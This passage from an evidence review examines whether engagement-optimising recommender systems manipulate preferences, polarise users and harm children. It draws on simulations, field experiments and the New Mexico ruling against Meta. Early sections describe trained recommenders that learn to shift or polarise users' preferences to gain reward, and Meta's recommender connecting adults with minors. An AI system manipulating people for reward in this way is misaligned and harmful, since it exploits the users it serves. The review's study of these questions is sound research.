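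This is Russell's mechanism in full, but Kasirzadeh and Evans had built a simulation in which it would work, and even there it brought little advantage. A crude policy that recommended the first ten articles at random, then stuck to whichever source had done best, earned about as much reward. The researchers see this as a further warning, because training kept producing the harmful policy when a much less harmful one was nearly as good. It also suggests that a company might lose little by avoiding the harmful one.

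### What the study behind the testimony found

The study Russell cited to the Senate, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), simulates users who gradually adopt preferences that the posts they expect to see will satisfy. The researchers represented preferences as directions on a circle and started everyone in roughly the same place. They made users' choices less random at two other places on the circle, so that a recommender could get more engagement from anyone it moved there.

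They compared a one-step recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning, and scored the chosen posts separately by users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
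| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column measures ordinary engagement, where the reinforcement learning recommender scores easily the highest. But it had changed its users' preferences, and by their original preferences, the posts they were now choosing had no value. Adding the three columns together, Carroll and colleagues rate this recommender 35% worse than the one-step version, which moved users in the same direction but less far. The third recommender, which the researchers penalised for moving people away from the two comparison points, avoided most of the damage but got about 30% less engagement.

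The study can't support the claim that extreme people are more predictable, because the researchers put the predictable regions on the circle themselves. They say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and that nobody has yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, was less careful in its announcement, which said the study had revealed that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate" people's preferences, beliefs and mood.

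In a fourth simulation, from *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022), the users of a network either cooperate with their contacts or cheat them, and copy whichever neighbours are doing better. A user stuck with a cheat may ask the recommender for a new contact. Carvalho counts these requests as engagement, so a steady supply of cheats increases engagement. He compared recommenders that maximise engagement with "aligned" ones, which maximise the final number of cooperators. The engagement maximisers usually left few cooperators, but in networks of 30 users the best of them left about half the population cooperating. The harm from maximising engagement depended partly on the size of the network.

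Carvalho also let recommenders compete for users in networks of 1,000. Training them at that scale would have taken too much computation, so he used simple rules instead, and his "engagement maximiser" just suggested contacts at random. An aligned recommender that began with 10% of the users, against the engagement maximiser's 90%, ended with slightly more than half. Cooperation reached 47%, compared with 6% when the engagement maximiser was the only recommender. Carvalho notes that a recommender trained under competition might learn to treat people well until it dominated and then exploit them.

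### Do real feeds look that far ahead?

All these results concern invented people. Whether they apply to real feeds depends first on whether those feeds take future engagement into account, which some now do.

The clearest comparison comes from *RecoMind* (2025), in which engineers at a video platform tested reinforcement learning against a one-step policy on 40 million users. With reinforcement learning, people watched 8.85% more videos, and views lasting at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. But the system was optimized only for results within a single session, which gives it little opportunity to change anyone's politics.

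Other systems optimize for longer-term outcomes. Engineers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou trained a model to account for the whole future relationship between a viewer and the person who makes the videos. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a test on 20% of users of the short-video feed in late 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, which the engineers consider a large gain on a platform of that size. Engineers at Pinterest, where people save pictures and ideas, trained a ranking model on whether people later came back to what they had saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on revisited items rose by between 0.95% and 1.42% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. In July 2026, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic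 Downstream Rewards Learning* reported statistically significant gains from another Pinterest method, which rewards a recommendation for the activity that follows it. That test covered 1.5% of home feed traffic for three to four weeks.

Russell's second condition therefore holds in some commercial systems, although X's published code still uses one-step ranking, adding up the predicted responses to each post. These experiments measured activity, which can rise because a system has put videos in a better order or reminded people of something they saved, so none of the gains shows that anyone's tastes changed.

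### Evidence from real users

Recommendations can affect what people like, at least for a while. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes earlier research in which the ratings displayed on a shopping site changed customers' own preferences at the moment of consumption. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) summarises a six-week experiment in which Liang and Willemsen randomly gave Spotify users either a personalised or a more representative playlist to start with. The initial increase in exploration gradually faded, so real tastes may be less pliable than the simulations assume.

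The most relevant field experiment is *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). A platform ran a temporary campaign for a socially useful purpose, and the researchers followed a randomised comparison after it ended. The campaign led people to engage with different material. The recommender learned from this and changed the mix of categories in their feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign. The researchers compared exposure, categories and individual users to separate the algorithm's adaptation from persuasion or novelty.

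This resembles the accidental route in the worked example, where people's behaviour shifted for some outside reason and an algorithm that was only following it made the shift last. It is good evidence that feeds can entrench a change. But the campaign's organisers started this change, and what lasted may have been a change in the feed as much as in its users.

Nobody has yet tested Russell's claim directly on a live feed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains why such research is difficult. Platforms restrict experiments on real users, and the observation periods are short. Simulations can run for any length of time, but they depend on their designers' assumptions. The broader literature doesn't settle the question either. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) judge the evidence for the first three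 ideas in their title to be mixed, and complain that almost every paper defines them differently. Stray works at the same Berkeley centre as Russell.

### A simpler explanation

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff, writing as zdgroff (2021), gave reasons to doubt that algorithms were already changing people. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would probably disappear in the noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want to click on. He also argued that a change in behavior can come from new information rather than new preferences. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may watch many more of its videos, but perhaps only because they now know it exists.

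A commenter in the same discussion, reallyeli, offered a simpler account. Extreme political posts get clicks now, so a system that maximises clicks shows them, and people who see a lot of them may become more extreme. The system doesn't have to learn to change people for this to happen. This account predicts much of what Russell's does, so even proof that a feed radicalised its users wouldn't show which is right.

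Two proposed experiments might show whether feeds learn to change people so as to predict them better. Freitas-Groff suggested giving one group of people a recommender and another group none, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. The commenter objected that this would not show why the algorithm behaved as it did, and thought it would be better to offer the algorithm a choice between a post with a high chance of a click and one with a lower chance that made people more polarised, as in the worked example's choice between 50% and 30%. Only a system that had learned to change its users for the sake of later clicks would pick the second post.

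Users become extreme on either account, but the remedy depends on which is right. If the simpler account is right, engineers can change which posts score well today. If Russell is right, a system that looks far enough ahead may find another way to the same result, and making it more capable will make the problem worse.

### Repeating what worked, or planning?

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, is sceptical for a different reason. He thinks the alignment problem is defined by systems that act deliberately and plan in new situations, which recommender systems don't do. He also thinks the evidence for the harms is poor. He argues that speculating about a technology with billions of users is barely better than guessing, and that the sensible response is to find out whether there is a problem before raising the alarm.

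Ivan Vendrov conceded to Shah that the evidence for specific problems with recommenders was weak and speculative, and said he would update the post he had written with Nixon to reflect this. But he didn't accept the point about planning. He replied that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning and could produce complex new sequences of actions in pursuit of an objective. They also work in a changing world, unlike the toy environments that alignment researchers often use, so they constantly encounter new situations.

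Shah asked how Vendrov knew this, and said that most reinforcement learning is better understood as repeating what worked before. He allowed that some of the very largest projects, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, might be exceptions.

Kuaishou's system confirms that some commercial feeds use reinforcement learning, as Vendrov said, but its engineers report no sign of the inventive planning that he described. On that point Shah has the better of the exchange. His objection does less damage to Russell than it may appear to, though, because a system needn't plan in Shah's sense in order to manipulate. The program that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained found out who its users were, polarised them and then profited, and all it had learned was which recommendation tended to pay best in each situation. Repeating what worked was enough. What Shah's argument does weaken is the idea that a feed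 is a small version of a machine that outwits its makers. (His doubts about whether alignment researchers should work on feeds at all are a separate matter.)

### What survives of Russell's claim

Russell is right that when recommendations affect what people like, a system rewarded for future clicks can sometimes get more of them by changing people's preferences. Engineers may create this incentive without noticing, and commercial systems rewarded for future engagement now exist. But there is no direct evidence for his claim that feeds have already learned to exploit the incentive. The further claim that making people more predictable makes them more politically extreme rests on common sense and on simulations that assumed something similar.

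The same incentive can apply to content unrelated to politics or extremism. If a teenager's appetite for dieting videos grows as she watches them, a system that plans ahead has an incentive to increase that appetite. Whether the videos then make her ill is a medical question, and none of the four simulations models health.

Russell has described a problem that would remain even with perfect data. In the World Economic Forum interview, he pointed out that users whom a feed had turned into fascists wouldn't complain, because they would believe they had been deluded before. We also can't forbid a system to change people's preferences, since reading a newspaper or going to university changes them too. He admitted he had no good answer to whether a system should serve people as they are now or as they will become. Comparing a feed with random recommendations, as Carroll and colleagues do, is one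 attempt at a neutral standard, but they offer it only as a rough approximation to having no recommender at all.

This creates a problem for researchers who audit feeds with surveys. People can report that a feed shows them things they don't want, but if the feed has changed what they want, they will say they are satisfied. To detect the change, a researcher would need to know what they wanted before they started using the feed.

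## Do ranking algorithms increase political polarisation?

A feed could turn people against each other by showing them hostile posts that get clicks, even if it hasn't learned to change people. Researchers have tested this on real platforms, mostly in the United States, and found effects on partisan hostility ranging from none to about two points on a 100-point scale.

"Polarisation" can mean several things, and a feed could increase any one of them without the others. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people who support the opposing party. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards each party from 0 to 100. Issue polarisation is disagreement about policy, such as how many immigrants to admit. Radicalisation occurs when a person moves towards extreme views or support for political violence, and it may affect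 very few people.

The effect of ranking also differs from the effect of using social media. People who quit Facebook lose its ranking algorithm, but they also lose their groups, their friends' posts and the arguments below them. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes the largest experiment of this kind, in which a random subset of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Affective polarisation fell slightly, but the fall wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier Facebook deactivation experiments, one of which reduced polarisation while the other increased hostility to outgroups.

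Other studies use chance differences in timing or geography, such as where the internet arrived first, to estimate the effects of social media on whole populations. These more consistently find that social media increases polarisation, hate crime and support for populists. But they can't show how much of the harm comes from ranking, because people could still organise and insult each other on a platform with no ranking algorithm.

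### The 2020 election studies

During the 2020 presidential election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which a random group of consenting users on both platforms saw the newest posts first for three months, while others kept the normal algorithm. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their affective and issue polarisation didn't change significantly.

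On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. It also showed people more political content on both platforms. If these changes affect hostility in opposite directions, their effects may have partly cancelled out. Iyer also reports that people in the chronological group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them were replacing one ranking algorithm with another.

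In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the theory that feeds polarise people by surrounding them with their own side. In an experiment with 23,377 participants, they demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics for a treatment group over three months. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity.

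The sample was large enough for Nyhan and colleagues to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on every measure, and they calculated that they could have detected an effect on affective polarisation as small as 0.019. But they had removed very little hostile material. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, and political posts made up just 6.9% of the typical Facebook user's feed to begin with. So the experiment is good evidence against the echo-chamber theory, at least for adults who had already used Facebook for years, but much weaker evidence about the effects of hostile posts.

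A third experiment in the series removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut untrustworthy news from 6.2% to 2.5% of the news they saw, and again polarisation didn't change significantly.

### Did Meta's emergency measures spoil the results?

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its feed during Guess and colleagues' experiment, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. The control group, meant to represent the ordinary algorithm, was therefore getting an unusually restrained version of it.

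*Science*, which had published the experiment, ran an editorial alongside the criticism. Its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, said no correction was necessary but the concerns needed prominence: "There's an election coming up, and we care about people citing this paper" (Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*). A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. The academics had final control over their analyses, and Meta couldn't block publication. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

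Bagchi and colleagues measured exposure to news, not polarisation, so their letter doesn't show that the ordinary algorithm would have made anyone more hostile. A newer paper from the same Meta project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), reports an experiment that cut users' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for several months and again found no measurable effect on attitudes. The 24% cut in the control group therefore probably didn't hide a large effect of misinformation.

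Meta was also trying to restrain inflammatory political posts. The exact timing and effect of most of the 63 changes remain secret, but if they made the normal feed less hostile, Guess and colleagues would have had less chance of finding a difference. This criticism applies less to the study by Nyhan and colleagues, because both of their groups used the emergency version of Facebook's algorithm.

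### Moving hostile posts up and down

The clearest evidence that ranking can affect hostility comes from research done without the platforms' cooperation. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepted people's X feeds and reordered them within seconds. A language model flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence or opposition to bipartisanship. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

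The study ran for ten days in summer 2024, and the researchers altered the feeds only on the last seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, they pushed flagged posts far down the feed, so the treated group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, they added such posts, and exposure rose by 23%. All participants were Democrats or Republicans whose feeds already contained some politics.

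People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the study 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, while those who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in American party hostility. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the effect could be close to zero. The final measurement was taken the day after the experiment, so the study doesn't show how long the change lasted. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling but not in the survey afterwards.

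*Science* published the work in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A larger and much longer experiment followed, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). It tested five alternative ranking algorithms, three chosen from a competition the researchers ran and two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in the United States. The sample was 9,386 people, including 2,729 controls who kept the platforms' own ranking.

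Two of the five algorithms promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth showed people posts that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties, and the fifth added articles from 95 credible news organisations.

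Together, the algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on the thermometer. Only two algorithms had statistically significant effects individually. One promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage (0.042 standard deviations), and the other added news (0.044). The algorithms did not measurably reduce support for political violence or increase empathy for the other side.

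Stray and colleagues note that their result is close to the 2.1 points in Piccardi's study and to the 0.96 points in an earlier Facebook experiment by Ro'ee Levy, who asked people to subscribe to news outlets they disagreed with. They suggest that such research may be producing replicable results. The agreement is encouraging but loose, since Piccardi measured only warmth towards the opposing party. Stray's longer study also depends on surveys that many participants didn't finish. The researchers received 5,700 responses just before the election and 3,739 in January, though they found no sign that the dropouts differed from those who stayed. Their extension also didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so changing a whole platform might have a larger effect.

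### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Unlike those two experiments, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested a platform's own algorithm against a feed without one. In the summer of 2023, without help from X, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

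The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Only the first four figures in the middle column are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Preference for conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
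| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, but it didn't make them dislike the other party more. Switching it off had no detectable political effect, as in the Meta study.

Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects because the algorithm changed whom some people followed. It showed people more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. Some of those who had newly switched to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in the chronological feed after the algorithm was turned off. The explanation is persuasive, though people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

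Two parties could both shift to the right without moving further apart, so such a shift isn't polarisation in itself. In this experiment, Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. That pattern would widen disagreement on issues, but the sample was too small to test it reliably.

### An engagement algorithm built for the purpose

Platforms adjust their feeds for many reasons besides engagement, and outsiders rarely know all of them. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), Brady and his colleagues avoided this problem by building their own algorithms on the open network Bluesky. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another put the newest first, and the third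 limited the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts.

The engagement feed showed people more outrage and politics than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports increases of up to roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users of the engagement feed also came to see people in their network as more hostile to the other party.

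Exploratory tests in *Redesigning algorithms* examined people's own hostility, as distinct from their beliefs about other people's, and found only a small and statistically insignificant rise in political sectarianism. They also found no detectable change in how extreme people's views on issues were. The sample was too small for these tests to settle much. Before the experiment began, one of Brady's referees warned that the proposed sample of 1,600 could detect effects no smaller than about 0.10 standard deviations, whereas Levy had found effects of 0.03 to 0.06 with more than 17,000 people. The final sample was only slightly larger than the proposed one.

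### YouTube and radicalisation

YouTube has long been the platform most often blamed for radicalisation, on the theory that its recommendations lead people step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. The research that Gauthier and colleagues summarise found little evidence that YouTube's algorithm traps people in "filter bubbles" of content they already agree with. Stray and colleagues cite experiments on simulated platforms, including one on YouTube recommendations whose title reports "limited polarization effects" from short-term exposure. They consider these experiments inconclusive because people may behave differently on real platforms.

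Evidence against filter bubbles isn't quite evidence against radicalisation, because experiments like those above compare averages, and an average can hide a serious effect on a few people. Suppose that a ranking algorithm turned one user in a thousand into an extremist, moving each by three standard deviations. The average would shift by 0.003 standard deviations, about a sixth of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could have detected. One in a thousand of the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month in 2020 is 231,000 people. Nothing in the experiments shows that this has happened, but they could not have detected it.

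To work out what the feed contributes to extremism, researchers would have to follow the small number of people who do become extreme. This is difficult because these people also look for extreme material themselves, and an algorithm that learns from their behaviour will then supply more of it.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they changed. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the posts they suspected of causing hostility, and hostility fell. Nyhan and colleagues found no effect when they changed whose posts people saw, but most of those posts were about neither politics nor news. Studies that compare chronological and ranked feeds change almost everything about the feed at once. On X, for example, the algorithm also showed people 21.5% more posts from entertainment accounts.

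The platforms also differ. In Piccardi's study, politics and social issues took up 32% of what people saw on X, several times their share of a typical Facebook feed. Platforms also change over time, and Allen and Tucker (2025) warn in *Platform-independent experiments on social media* that later changes to an algorithm may invalidate earlier findings about it. The Meta experiments took place on Facebook in late 2020, and the Gauthier experiment took place on X in the summer of 2023, more than six months after Elon Musk bought it.

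The experiments may also be too short and come too late. Bak-Coleman, Narayanan and colleagues compare them to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, someone who has spent ten years learning to despise Republicans on Facebook might still despise them after three months with a different feed. On X, switching the algorithm on affected users' opinions on issues and switching it off didn't reverse those effects, which fits this argument well. The results for affective polarisation don't fit it, because neither switch had an effect.

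Bak-Coleman and colleagues also argue that experiments on individuals can't measure an algorithm's effect on a society. A person with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. If the algorithm makes everyone's friends angrier, it affects the treatment and control groups alike, so comparing them won't reveal the effect. The problem is worse if politicians and publishers write angrier posts because the algorithm promotes such posts, since these reach everyone, including people who have never opened the app.

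Some evidence supports an effect at this level. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that if everybody on X had a chronological feed, the debate would become less segregated into camps, although an experiment on individuals wouldn't show this. But segregation here means who interacts with whom, and people can be segregated without disliking each other. Stray and colleagues expect effects on a whole platform to be larger than those they measured, partly because people who become less hostile share fewer hostile posts and partly because creators adapt to whatever the ranking rewards. They cite evidence that creators do adapt, but their own experiment couldn't measure it.

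A sceptic can fairly reply that if experiments on individuals can't detect a social effect, their failure to find one isn't evidence that it exists. The history of American polarisation also limits how much ranking can explain. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap between Americans' feelings about the two parties has widened by about 0.6 points a year for four decades. Ranking by engagement became central to social media only in the 2010s, so it may have sped up the trend but can't have started it.

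### Is optimisation the cause?

If a feed makes people more hostile, this counts against engagement optimisation only if the harm comes from what the system maximises, rather than from other differences between a modern feed and a list of the newest posts. For example, X's algorithm adds posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow. Companies also demote some kinds of content for their own reasons, and an owner's political preferences may affect the feed. Gauthier and colleagues say that their findings depend partly on the preferences of X's owner, although they also cite research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Musk bought the company.

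The case currently rests on combining two findings. Milli and colleagues found in an audit of Twitter, and Brady's team found on Bluesky, that engagement ranking shows people more hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues found on X that hostile posts make people colder towards their opponents. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) adds a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together divided audiences further and led people to consume more extreme content, though this result concerns what people read rather than how they feel about each other.

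Together, the two findings imply that switching from a chronological feed to an engagement-ranked one should increase affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues looked for that effect on X and didn't find it. Guess and colleagues tested only the opposite switch, on Facebook and Instagram, and found no significant fall in polarisation. The effect may be too small to detect, or other parts of the algorithm may offset it.

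The link between engagement and hostility is also weaker than critics often assume. Piccardi and colleagues found that flagged posts got no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts got more than non-political ones. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the alternative algorithms cut the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased it on X by 0.32. If a less hostile ranking can keep people on X for longer, X's own feed wasn't maximising their time, and these figures show no commercial benefit from some of its hostility. However, people given the alternative algorithms reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those whose feeds had gained news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

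The evidence supports the modest claim that ranking can make people a degree or two warmer or colder towards the other party, and that engagement ranking probably makes them colder on at least some platforms. It doesn't support Harris's claim that feeds are a main cause of political division, let alone Russell's claim that they caused the resurgence of fascism.

A decisive experiment would give whole regions, or new users of a platform, feeds that differ only in how heavily they weight engagement, and follow them for years. If optimisation is the cause, hostility should rise with that weight. Once politicians and publishers have had time to respond, it should also rise among people who don't use the platform. Only the platforms could run such an experiment, because outside researchers can reorder volunteers' feeds but can't change what the volunteers' friends, newspapers and politicians have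 an incentive to post.

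## Does engagement-driven design harm children?

Besides ranking posts with an algorithm, Instagram sends children notifications, shows them how many likes a classmate's photo has, and can put them in touch with strangers. People who say social media harms children may be referring to any of these features, but only some of the harms come from a system that optimizes for the wrong objective.

| Suspected cause | Example | What engagement optimisation contributes |
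| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent | A boy scrolls until two in the morning and can't stay awake in class | Ranking can lengthen sessions, but so can friends and boredom |
| Ranking | A girl watches a few dieting videos and the feed supplies many more | This is the optimiser at work |
| Design features | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, like counts | People design these, often to raise engagement, and they work without any learning system |
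| Contact with abusers | An adult finds a child's account and sends a message | A lot if the platform recommended the account, nothing if the adult searched for it |
| Harmful content | Bullying, or posts that encourage self-harm | Users make it, but ranking may spread it |

A newest-first feed would stop the platform from showing a dieting child more and more diet videos, but the child could still scroll endlessly, get notifications at midnight and read insults from classmates.

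### When the algorithm recommends a child

The strongest evidence that the algorithms themselves harm children concerns sexual exploitation and comes from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Judge Bryan Biedscheid sets it out in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

In June 2019, Meta employees reported internally that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers. Their tests also showed that anyone who followed minors' accounts was recommended similar ones. In October 2020, an employee wrote in an internal chat that the People You May Know feature was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the product was "very good at connecting people with interests",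 including men interested in little girls.

Recommending children's accounts to these adults fits the definition of misaligned optimisation better than anything in the research on polarisation. The recommender selected accounts that a user would engage with, even for users whom presumably nobody at Meta wanted to help. The causal link is also unusually direct, and Meta can check its own records to see whether it recommended a child's account to an adult.

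The figures come from one internal study and one employee's message, and they don't show how many of the contacts led to abuse. Removing recommendations wouldn't end the problem, since a representative of New Mexico testified that criminals mainly use Snapchat for sextortion, in which they threaten to publish a victim's intimate pictures. But Biedscheid concluded that the most significant harm from exploitation on Facebook and Instagram came from algorithms recommending adults and adolescents to each other. Biedscheid also found that WhatsApp, which recommends neither people nor posts, had not contributed to the harm in New Mexico.

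### Two questions about mental health

Most of the scientific dispute is about depression and anxiety. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who wrote the bestseller *The Anxious Generation*, and his colleague Zach Rausch put the case against the platforms in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026). They ask separately whether ordinary use is reasonably safe for an adolescent today, and whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a substantial cause of the rise in teenage mental illness that followed.

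They answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and offer seven lines of evidence. Three are testimony from young people, from the adults around them, and from company documents. The other four are academic: studies that compare heavy and light users at one point in time, studies that follow the same people over time, experiments in which people cut their use, and natural experiments, such as the arrival of broadband in some places before others.

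Many young adults regret that some social media platforms exist. In a survey that Haidt and Rausch ran with the Harris Poll, 34% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished that Instagram had never been invented, compared with 47% for TikTok and 15% for YouTube. Haidt and Rausch also cite an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in which students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. But the students were willing to pay to have most people on their campus, themselves included, give up the apps.

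Such answers are good evidence that many people would prefer a world without these products, but they don't show that the products make people ill. The trap that Bursztyn describes also doesn't depend on an algorithm. People stay because their friends are there, and they would have the same reason to stay on a site that showed the newest posts first.

Teenagers report both harms and benefits from social media. In surveys by the Pew Research Center that Haidt and Rausch cite, 25% of teenage girls said social media harmed their mental health and 50% said it hurt their sleep. But 74% of teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel more accepted or supported. Haidt and Rausch reply that a product can be unsafe even if most of its users benefit, and they compare social media to alcohol. They are right about safety, but a girl who blames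 Instagram for her unhappiness may still be wrong about the cause.

Haidt and Rausch ask readers to judge by the standard of a civil trial, in which the more probable side wins, but their own reasoning fits this standard badly. They say civil courts use it because neither kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Yet they also argue that wrongly calling social media safe would be catastrophic, while wrongly calling it unsafe would do little harm. If the first mistake were four times as bad as the second, a government should restrict children's access whenever the probability of harm is above 20%. This could be a good argument for an age limit, but it doesn't show that social media probably harms children.

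Haidt and Rausch admit that the chapter makes the case for the prosecution, and they urge people to read their critics. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, calls the chapter extraordinarily effective persuasion but "deeply problematic as science", partly because prosecutors present only one side.

### What the sceptics dispute

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote one of the best-known replies to Haidt, a 2024 review of his book in *Nature* titled *The great rewiring*. She argued that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he described and found small associations, inconsistent ones or none. When they did find a link over time, she wrote, it was often because young people who already had mental health problems used social media more or differently.

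A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) that the research didn't support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. But the committee accepted that the platforms could harm some adolescents and benefit others.

In 2023, New Mexico high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less, and 25% more likely to have attempted suicide, according to the First Judicial District Court. We would expect such a gap if social media causes depression, but also if depressed teenagers scroll more, or if trouble at home causes both depression and heavy use.

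Trends across countries don't settle whether social media harms young people. Haidt and Rausch point out that 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. But according to the World Happiness Report's summary, which a blog reposted as *happiness and social media* (2026), young people's happiness hasn't fallen relative to adults' in much of the world, even though social media is equally common there. Both can be true because the measures differ. Together they suggest that if social media lowers young people's well-being, the effect depends heavily on where they live.

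The summary in Commbox's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) also compares social media use with a sense of belonging at school. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, the gain in life satisfaction associated with moving from low to high belonging is four times as large as the gain associated with moving from heavy to light social media use. Across 47 countries, it is six times as large. These are also correlations, and a girl may feel that she doesn't belong at school because her classmates humiliate her on Instagram.

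Much of the disagreement is about whether a small effect matters. According to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026), the Happier Lives Institute accepts that many scholars would consider an effect of 0.09 standard deviations fairly trivial, but argues that it could still do substantial harm across millions of young people. Suppose that 15% of teenagers score above the threshold for depression on a questionnaire whose scores follow a bell curve. If everyone's score gets worse by 0.09 standard deviations, the share above the threshold rises to 17.2%, or 22,000 more teenagers in every million. No parent or doctor could detect such a change in one child. But a study biased by the same amount would show the same increase even if social media had no effect, so researchers need experiments to distinguish a real effect from bias.

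### Few experiments involve children

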